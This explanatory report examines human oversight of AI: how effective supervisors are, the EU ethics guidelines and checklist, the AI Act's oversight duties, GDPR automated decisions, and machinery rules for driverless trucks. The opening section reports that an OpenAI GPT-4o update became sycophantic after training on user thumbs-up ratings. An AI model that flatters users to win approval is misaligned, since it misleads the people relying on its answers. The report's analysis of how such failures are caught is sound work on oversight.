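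Before the release, the company's standard tests of behaviour mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable figures and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

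The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because it also measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' preference for agreeable answers can distort training, and it could also make the trial's results look good.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

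OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an early test phase with volunteers. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

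### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

Reviewing outputs after the fact can also be dull, and bored reviewers may stop looking closely. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors for three months in a university statistics course whose 159 students discussed exercises with a chatbot. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down what the chatbot should have done differently. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of these comments before they affected students, so the research team used them only once, in week nine, to rewrite the system prompt. The new prompt told the chatbot to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

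The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires and held workshops after six and 12 weeks. In the first workshop, tutors called the task boring and tedious, and seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments had any effect. The task came up less and less in the weekly meetings. The new prompt arrived with five changes to the tutors' software.

| Change | How the tutors responded |
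|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | They valued the control and could pick more interesting conversations |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It gave them a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on their own feedback | They found it useful but wanted comments more often |
| The revised system prompt | They liked seeing an effect but wanted it to continue |
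| Messages to students | Some used them to correct problems directly, but students could not reply |
| A list of conversations to read later | They said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |

After the changes, seven tutors reported a greater sense of mastery and the eighth reported no change. Yet in the second workshop, all eight still questioned whether their comments made a difference. All but one rated the task the same or lower than before for connection to other people, even though they had praised the sharing page. The researchers suspect that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task gave them.

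The tutors also disagreed about what the chatbot ought to do. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The researchers argue that better software can show such disagreements but cannot settle them. The teaching staff, or someone else with the authority, has to choose a standard. Otherwise, the standard will depend on which tutor reads the conversation. Training a model on the tutors' comments as they stood would give it contradictory instructions.

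The study involved only eight tutors, covered about three weeks of the new software and tested six changes at once, so it can suggest what helped but can't measure the effect of any one change. It also examined how the work felt to the tutors, rather than how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught. The chatbot had 2,493 interactions with students, far more than the tutors could read closely. The popular filter could make mistakes harder to count, because the conversations tutors choose to read aren't a random sample.

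### Can people and models learn from each other?

Some of the tutors said they learned from the conversations, and a few researchers have designed systems with this goal. In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023), experts and a model repeatedly exchange feedback on how to classify messages, and both adjust their understanding of the task. The experts are meant to correct the model's biases and keep it from getting worse over time, while the model is meant to show them patterns they had missed. The researchers developed a system called Fusion in two case studies of online forums, one about drug trafficking and one about hacker attacks. They then ran two experiments that tracked both human and machine learning over eight rounds. The experiments test the idea directly, but they cover one kind of task, and eight rounds cannot show whether people keep what they learn after months on the job.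 Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI among the subjects with too little research.

Board games offer evidence that people can learn from machines. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) cites findings that human Go players improved significantly after an AI program introduced new strategies, and that chess grandmasters could apply ideas from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. It also describes games as a rare case of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. Games may be unusually well suited to this kind of learning because a player who tries a new move soon finds out who won, while a pipe inspector may not find out for years whether a faint line was a crack.

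Learning from a model can also make people worse at checking it, as with the clinician in the first section who had come to see danger where the warning system would. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* raises the same worry about tutors who learn from the chatbot. The water company could test for this by showing its inspectors photographs of pipes it has already dug up, without the model's answers. Inspectors who have learned to recognise cracks should do better than before, even on photographs the model gets wrong, while those who have only learned to predict the model's answers will repeat its mistakes.

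## Why does European ethics guidance call for human oversight?

The water company pays inspectors to check its model because they help it miss fewer cracks. If they stopped catching errors, it could stop paying them. Decisions about people are different, because someone whose benefit claim was rejected by software may want a person to look at it, even if people make more mistakes than the software.

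European ethics guidance relies on both kinds of reason. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission asked it for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. The draft guidelines drew more than 500 comments. The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, and the Commission published it as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

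The guidelines are voluntary, so no authority can fine a company for ignoring them. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but wrote mainly about ethics and robustness. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. He also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. If he is right, people should ask whether they can trust the company that uses a system and the staff who supervise it.

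The group based its guidance on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results. It turned these into seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. The others cover safety and technical reliability, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

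### From fundamental rights to oversight

The group's main argument for oversight starts from the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It has four steps:

1. Fundamental rights protect people's freedom and autonomy.
2. People who interact with AI must therefore keep control over their own lives. AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them without justification.
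3. When designers divide work between people and machines, they should leave people a meaningful opportunity to choose.
4. Leaving that opportunity means securing human oversight of the work processes in AI systems.

The last step is the weakest because it leaves unclear whose choice oversight protects. A driver who can refuse a navigation system's suggested route is both the supervisor and the person whose autonomy is at stake. But when a clerk can overrule software that rejects benefit claims, the choice belongs to the clerk. The claimant has no more control than before and may never learn that a clerk was involved.

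Two other principles, prevention of harm and fairness, help the claimant more. Prevention of harm supports oversight because a person who can stop a system may be able to limit the damage. The group wanted particular attention paid to harm where one side has more power or information, such as between employers and employees or governments and citizens. Fairness includes being able to contest a decision and obtain a remedy. To do that, the claimant needs to know who is accountable and how the decision was made. Someone with the power to change the decision also has to hear the complaint.

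Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together* that academic writers have mostly followed the argument from autonomy. They also point out that the EU's later AI Act describes the purpose of oversight in terms of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not autonomy.

### Three forms of oversight

The group described three forms of oversight, and repeated the definitions in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist for organisations:

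- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person is able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- *Human-on-the-loop* means that people are able to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system's operation.
- *Human-in-command* means that people are able to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it in a particular situation, set how much discretion people keep, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

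An inspector who can reopen any inspection that the software has closed is in the loop by this definition, but on the loop by Baum and Laux's. The group's own definition of human-on-the-loop is puzzling. It includes human involvement in design, which every system has, and monitoring of the running system, but not the ability to change what the system does. Read literally, it would cover someone who can only watch the system run. The group mentions the power to override only under human-in-command.

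Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the guidelines for all three terms and match them to levels of risk. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks more like human-in-the-loop by the group's definitions. A company that claims to have a "human in command" could therefore mean either a board that decides whether to buy the software or an employee who checks its answers.

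The group wrote that having a person in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It is impossible in emergency braking, for instance. A person could check every message in a spam filter, at great expense, but most people would rather receive some spam than have a stranger read all their email.

The group's rule is that, all other things being equal, a system with less human oversight needs more extensive testing and stricter governance. For example, if a system gets 1% of cases wrong and a supervisor catches 60% of the errors, 0.4% of cases end in an uncorrected error. Without the supervisor, the system would need an error rate of 0.4% to be as safe. To be about 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, testers need about 750 correct answers in a row, compared with about 300 for a rate of 1%.

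A company can safely apply the rule in reverse, testing less because it has a supervisor, only if it has measured how many errors the supervisor catches. If the supervisor actually catches 5% of errors instead of 60%, then 0.95% of cases end in an uncorrected error, almost as many as with no supervisor.

The group also gave special attention to systems that affect individuals, directly or indirectly, and accepted that some of its requirements may matter less in other applications, such as industrial ones. A model that predicts when a pump will need new bearings raises few questions about anyone's autonomy. But whether the requirements matter less depends on what the system does rather than where it is used. A factory that uses such a model might also use cameras to score how fast its employees work, and those employees have as much reason to want a fair hearing as a benefit claimant does.

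### What the 2020 checklist asks

The group tested an early version of ALTAI in the second half of 2019, using two questionnaires and 50 in-depth interviews with companies. Organisations can use the final version, published in July 2020, to assess their own systems, choosing the questions that suit each system. The group does not guarantee that a system that does well in the assessment meets the seven requirements. The group recommends assessing the effect on fundamental rights first, then answering the questions with a mixed team that could include developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system.

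The part on oversight is short. The organisation first records whether the system is self-learning or autonomous and which of the three forms of oversight it has. It then answers four questions:

- Have the supervisors had specific training in how to exercise oversight?
- Is there a way to detect and respond to adverse effects on users or on the people the system affects?
- Is there a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
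- Are there specific controls to deal with the system's self-learning or autonomous nature?

Questions in other parts of ALTAI matter as much to a supervisor, including those on procedures against over-reliance, a process for results with low confidence, logs of the system's decisions, fallback plans, and the risk that staff will lose skills. ALTAI also covers *redress by design*, which means planning from the start how to find and correct wrong decisions, including those made by a system that is working perfectly. For example, a system with a 1% error rate can work as designed and still wrongly reject 100 of 10,000 valid claims.

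Most of the questions can be answered by showing that a safeguard exists, without showing that it works. The clerk in the first section approves every draft decision within a second or two. The benefits office could still answer yes to all four oversight questions if it gave the clerk an hour's training, set up a complaints address, installed a stop button and limited the software's updates. A memo telling staff to read carefully might count as a procedure against over-reliance. The trial version in the 2019 guidelines had a more specific question about who the "human in control" was, and when and with what tools they could intervene. The final list leaves it out, and has no question about how long the clerk has for each claim or how many planted errors the clerk would catch.

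### Would the reasons survive a better machine?

The guidelines and later writing give four main reasons for oversight: better decisions, respect for the person affected, fairness, and having someone to hold responsible. One way to separate these reasons is to ask how far each would still apply if a machine made fewer errors than its supervisor would make alone.

A human supervisor can improve decisions even when the machine is more accurate, but may stop doing so as the machine improves. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and its supervisor, working alone, would get 80 wrong. The supervisor changes only the answers that look clearly mistaken, which corrects 15 errors but makes 10 correct answers wrong, so the number of errors falls to 45. Now suppose a new version of the machine gets only 10 cases wrong. If the supervisor still catches 30% of the errors and makes correct answers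 wrong at the same rate, they remove about three errors and add about ten, which raises the total to 17. Whether a supervisor improves decisions therefore has to be measured, and the result can change when the model changes.

Corrêa and colleagues write that supervisors may fail to catch errors because they rely too much on the system, lack time, or lack the knowledge to challenge it. The researchers still think human oversight seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. That is a reasonable default when nobody has measured the effect, but it is hard to defend once measurements show that supervisors make things worse. Ben Green, whose evidence a later section examines, argues that people often cannot do what oversight policies require of them.

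Respect for the person affected doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way. The group wrote that dignity requires treating people as moral subjects, not merely as objects to sort and score. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it and respond. A more accurate machine doesn't satisfy that wish. Having a person involved doesn't guarantee it either, since a clerk can click "approve" without reading, and people sorted and scored each other long before computers did.

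Corrêa and colleagues make a related argument based on empathy. They describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home, and offers extra time or another kind of exam. This is partly the argument that human oversight leads to better decisions, because the teacher learns information that the grading software lacked. But even if the software had that information, the teacher would still have to decide how much allowance to make. That decision may have no correct answer, and the student may care who makes it.

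Respect for people's autonomy can also count against oversight. If software misreads 2% of scans and a doctor misreads 5%, a patient might sensibly choose the software. If she asked the doctor not to overrule it, it would be odd for the doctor to do so out of respect for her autonomy. The argument from respect therefore supports a right to ask for human review better than it supports human review of every case.

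When a machine is more accurate than a person overall, fairness in outcomes is a reason for human oversight only if the machine is less accurate than the person for some group. Suppose software decides on 1,000 job applicants, 100 of whom have foreign qualifications. It makes 18 mistakes among the other 900 and 22 among these 100, an error rate of 4% overall but 22% for the smaller group. A recruiter who gets 6% wrong in both groups is less accurate overall. But if the recruiter decides on the applicants with foreign qualifications and the software decides on the rest, the total falls from 40 mistakes to about 24. The company has to count errors separately for each group to discover this. Recruiters may also have biases of their own.

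People need to be able to contest a machine's decisions just as much when the machine is very accurate. Someone it wrongly rejects is no less wronged because such errors are rare, and may find it harder to be believed. But an appeal happens after the decision, usually at the request of the person affected, and works best if the reviewer did not take part in the original decision. It does not require anyone to supervise the thousands of cases that nobody disputes.

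The argument from responsibility also holds for accurate systems, because even rare errors can do serious harm. Corrêa and colleagues explain that legal liability is meant to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing. Software can't pay compensation or fear punishment, so the law needs a person or an organisation to hold liable. But the supervisor is only one candidate. The company that built the system or the one that chose to use it could pay compensation, and either has more power than a clerk to prevent the next error. Holding the supervisor responsible is also awkward when the system is accurate. If overruling it is usually a mistake, a careful supervisor will nearly always accept its decisions, and will then have to answer for its errors too.

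### When the supervisor absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, then a researcher at the institute Data & Society, called this problem a *moral crumple zone*. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over the machine. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

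One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly with unreliable speed readings, and the airline's pilots had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Blaming only the pilots gives the airline and the manufacturer less reason to change anything.

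An office can create a crumple zone without any accident. Suppose the benefits office expects its clerk to sign off on 400 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If a newspaper reports a disastrous rejection, the office can truthfully reply that a member of staff signed off on it. The clerk's name is on the form, even though the managers chose the software and set the target. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite similar worries in medicine, where doctors and patients could become scapegoats for opaque AI systems.

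Elish's objection applies most directly to the argument from responsibility. If a supervisor's purpose is to take the blame, a powerless one serves it as well as a powerful one and costs less. But the objection doesn't excuse every supervisor who misses an error. A clerk with half an hour per claim, good training and the authority to say no may have been careless. Whether a supervisor is at fault depends on whether they could reasonably have noticed the problem and done something about it.

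To remedy this, Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend training supervisors rigorously and giving them enough authority to challenge the system. Two other responses redefine oversight.

### Control without a hand on the switch

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if those actions come from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to machines, with two conditions.

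*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Suppose the benefits office wants to pay everyone who is entitled, but its software rejects any claim with a misspelt street name. The software is not tracking the office's reasons, even if someone watches it closely.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The hurried clerk probably doesn't meet this condition. The manager who bought the software might, but only after learning how it works and where it fails.

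On this account, meaningful control doesn't require someone to watch the system as it runs, and having a person press a button for every decision isn't enough to provide it. This answers Elish's objection in principle, because responsibility goes to someone who understands the system rather than whoever is nearest. The account also applies to the very accurate machine, which people can control through its design and the limits on its use.

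The conditions are hard to apply. Designers, managers and claimants may have different moral reasons, and software could track a manager's wish to save money. An office could also formally meet the tracing condition by having a junior manager sign a statement that they understand the system. This would only shift blame for the system's failures from the staff below to that manager, who may have little control over it.

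### Designing for supervisors who fail

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) starts instead with the supervisor's weaknesses. Laux, the legal scholar who later wrote with Baum, argues that institutions should expect that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad incentives, as democracies do with officials. Voters do not have to trust a minister completely, because elections, courts and a free press limit the damage a bad minister can do.

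Laux proposes six principles for treating supervisors in a similar way. They should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and have limited powers. They should also work transparently and be accountable, so that people can challenge their decisions in court. In the benefits office, clerks could record why they accepted or changed a draft, rotate between jobs and decide difficult claims in pairs. The office could publish how often clerks overrule the software, and claimants could appeal to a tribunal.

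These measures make failures easier to find and make the people who organise the work share responsibility for them. If a clerk approves 400 drafts a day and the log shows no reasons or changes, it is evidence against the office as much as the clerk. In a related proposal, Green recommends shifting from human to institutional oversight as the main safeguard.

But more supervisors do not always mean more protection. If two clerks each miss 40% of errors and work independently, together they miss only 16%. If the second clerk sees the first one's answer and copies it, the pair still misses 40%, and each clerk can blame the other. Pairs also cost about twice as much, so the office would have to limit them to the claims where a mistake does the most harm. An office that gives its clerks 72 seconds per claim is unlikely to pay for pairs if the guidelines are voluntary.

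## What does EU law require of the human supervisor?

The ethics guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Its rules on oversight apply to the *provider*, such as the company that sells software for benefit claims, and to the *deployer*, such as the office that uses it. Both have to make sure that the clerk who supervises the software can understand it, overrule it and stop it. The clerk has no separate duties under these rules, so a clerk who approves 400 drafts a day without reading them isn't breaking the Act, though the office may be.

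The rules cover only systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*, and they do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Which systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. One is through product safety law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I to the Act, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. These laws cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

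The other way a system can be high-risk is through its purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Public benefits are also on the list. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

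The water company's crack detector is harder to classify. Annex III covers safety components in the water supply, and the 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component. The definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure would endanger either. A detector meant to prevent bursts that flood homes would probably qualify, but one that only helps to plan next year's repair budget might not.

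A provider can also decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider has to document this decision and register the system, but no authority reviews the decision before the system goes on sale. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap because the criteria for the exception don't account for automation bias, through which a system meant only to support a person's assessment can still sway it.

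A promise that someone will sign off on every decision does not change an AI system's classification under the EU AI Act, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification*. The draft dates from May 2026 and, according to PLMJ's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is not legally binding.

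### What Article 14 gives the supervisor

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

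The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page then lists five things that the supervisor must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
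- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The last two are the powers a supervisor on the loop needs. Nothing in the list requires the system to wait for consent, so Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop in the strict sense.

Remote biometric identification systems are an exception. They identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. As with the paired clerks in the previous section, the second check adds nothing if one person copies the other.

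The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so people may lose the second check where they need it most. When the police use a system that identifies people from recorded material, Article 26 still forbids them to take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

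### Who has to do what in a benefits office

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. For the benefits software, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Who | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | Designs a screen on which clerks can understand, change and reject drafts and stop the system. Writes instructions and specifies oversight measures for the office. | Collects reports of problems and corrects them. |
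| Benefits office (deployer) | Chooses and trains clerks and gives them authority and support. Checks that the system is registered. | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months. Tells claimants that it uses the system. Suspends it and reports to the authorities if it may pose a serious risk. |
| Clerk (supervisor) | Receives training. | Checks drafts and can overrule them, as the office's employee. |

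Suppose the instructions specify that a clerk needs five minutes to check a draft. One clerk can check 96 drafts in an eight-hour day, so an office with 400 drafts a day needs five clerks. If it leaves the work to one clerk, it is not following the instructions and would struggle to show that it gave that clerk the necessary support.

But if the instructions don't mention time, the office has much more room to argue. Article 26 sets no minimum time for checking a case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company that sells software by promising to save staff time also has little reason to specify five minutes.

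### When a person's presence is not enough

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs the use of personal data and has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

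The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. A bank could buy a credit score, have an employee sign each refusal and argue that a person made the decision. The agency that produced the score could reply that it only calculated a number. The applicant would then have no automated decision to object to, even if the score had determined the outcome.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, including how much the score influenced the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test is whether the final loan decision was decisively based on the score, even if the bank's employee had real power to decide otherwise.

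The same reasoning could apply to the clerk who approves each draft within two seconds. The clerk is technically in the loop, but the software determines the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that an office could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act, with trained staff who know about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

It can be hard to prove that a score was decisive, because a loan officer who nearly always agrees with it may still be reading the files. The bank could learn more by having officers judge some files before seeing the score.

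Baum and Laux think Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a person took part in the decision, so an employee who signs everything might seem to satisfy it. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and signing everything is not effective oversight. In their terms, a well-prepared supervisor on the loop can protect people better than a powerless one in the loop.

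The SCHUFA judgment weakens this contrast, because the court considered more than the employee's formal role. Article 22 gives a right to the person affected, while Article 14 sets a design requirement for the company that makes the system. A rejected applicant may care more about having someone reconsider the case than about how well the software's interface was designed.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

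As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and they found no explanation for this in the Act's legislative history. People can also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*, when they distrust a system that is more accurate than they are.

Their main criticism is that the Act makes the provider responsible for a problem that arises at the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, much of the training and whether staff have to answer for their decisions, all of which can affect automation bias. For example, the software company can warn clerks not to trust every draft, but it cannot extend the 72 seconds they have for each claim.

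Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together. If deployers must assign competent, trained and supported people, they should also have to make these people aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this reading plausible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Providers may also assume that a notice on the screen is enough to ensure awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to check whether the measures work. But measures that make supervisors too distrustful of the system can lead them to reject correct outputs, which harms the deployer and the people whose cases they get wrong.

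Enforcement would be difficult. If a clerk approves one wrong rejection, an investigator can't tell whether the cause was automation bias or an ordinary mistake. A log that shows 400 approvals at two seconds each is much better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine such records, because recreating the work as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive.

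People also sometimes disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which hiring software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The software's provider requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the selection falls below the limit. The employer may still consider it fair, and with so few candidates, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, so a supervisor who accepts the list has not necessarily made an error.

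### Authority, time and motives

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its guidance on oversight, the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), is about practice and offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- the system gives supervisors a way to intervene and override it;
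- they have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions;
- they have *agency*, which means that they are really able to overrule it when appropriate;
- they have *fitting intentions*, which means that they are trying to reduce risks to the people affected.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the first two conditions fairly directly. Article 26 covers part of the third by requiring supervisors to have authority, but formal authority may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help they would get. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

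Neither article explicitly requires fitting intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows why they matter. Its software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set targets for how many to issue, and many employees processed them without proper review. More training in how the software worked would not have removed the incentive to ignore its mistakes.

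The EDPS also recommends stable jobs, fair pay and enough time for each review. The time needed depends on the judgment involved. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is acting autonomously and to supervise it accordingly. This is consistent with the SCHUFA judgment, since in both cases the system's actual influence on a decision matters more than who formally makes it.

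### The dates and the missing standards

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (the *Digital Omnibus on AI*), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The oversight duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. On 20 November 2026, Legal 500 still gave both dates and advised companies not to count on a further extension.

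If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities are subject to an additional rule. The amendment's recitals apply this date test to each type and model, not to each copy sold. A private employer that buys hiring software in March 2028 could therefore have weaker legal duties if that model first went on sale in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

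One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so no published standard settled what counts as effective oversight.

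A standard could require tests, such as planting known errors and counting how many the supervisors catch. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. They doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require experiments for every high-risk system, because of the cost, and suggest an expert-approved checklist instead. But like the 2020 checklist, it could show that safeguards exist without showing that they work.

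### Which law covers a driverless mining truck?

A driverless mining truck is a machine, so its manufacturer has to follow the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. The original AI Act could also have applied if the truck needed an outside assessment and used AI as a safety component, such as to detect people in its path. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the 2026 amendment removed this overlap by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B.

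The amended Act applies only a short list of its articles to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The truck's detection system can still meet the definition of high-risk AI, but the Act does not require its manufacturer to provide the five abilities, or the mine to assign trained supervisors.

*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes a long dispute over such products. The European Parliament wanted to exempt AI in machinery, toys, connected devices and medical devices, arguing that these industries already had strict rules and that adding more would raise costs. Products that remain in Section A may also get some relief. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product rules offer equal or better protection and can replace parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14.

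A mine's other software may still need oversight under the AI Act. Annex III lists workforce management, so a system that scores drivers to decide whom to promote would normally be high-risk. Articles 14 and 26 would then apply to that system, but not to a driverless truck's collision-avoidance AI.

The truck's supervisor does have some protection under the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. Its Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function must:

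- give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position;
- alert the supervisor to present or approaching dangers that require intervention;
- let the supervisor stop and start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see the area directly or through cameras and the protective devices are working.

The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so the truck has to stop if that function fails. The supervisor is still on the loop, because the truck does not wait for consent before it turns or dumps its load.

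These requirements are more concrete than Article 14, but they concern the machine and its controls. They do not mention automation bias or limit how many trucks one person may supervise. If one person supervises 20 trucks and each sends an alert every 40 minutes on average, the supervisor will receive an alert about every two minutes. The manufacturer could meet the requirement to send each alert even if the supervisor had no time to deal with it. General workplace safety law requires employers to manage such risks but leaves much of the detail to them.

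Manufacturers also have to assess the risks of their machines without waiting for new harmonised standards. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and consider the latest science to reduce the risk of liability. For a driverless truck, that should include evidence on how many machines one person can safely watch.

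## How do people work with AI systems in mining?

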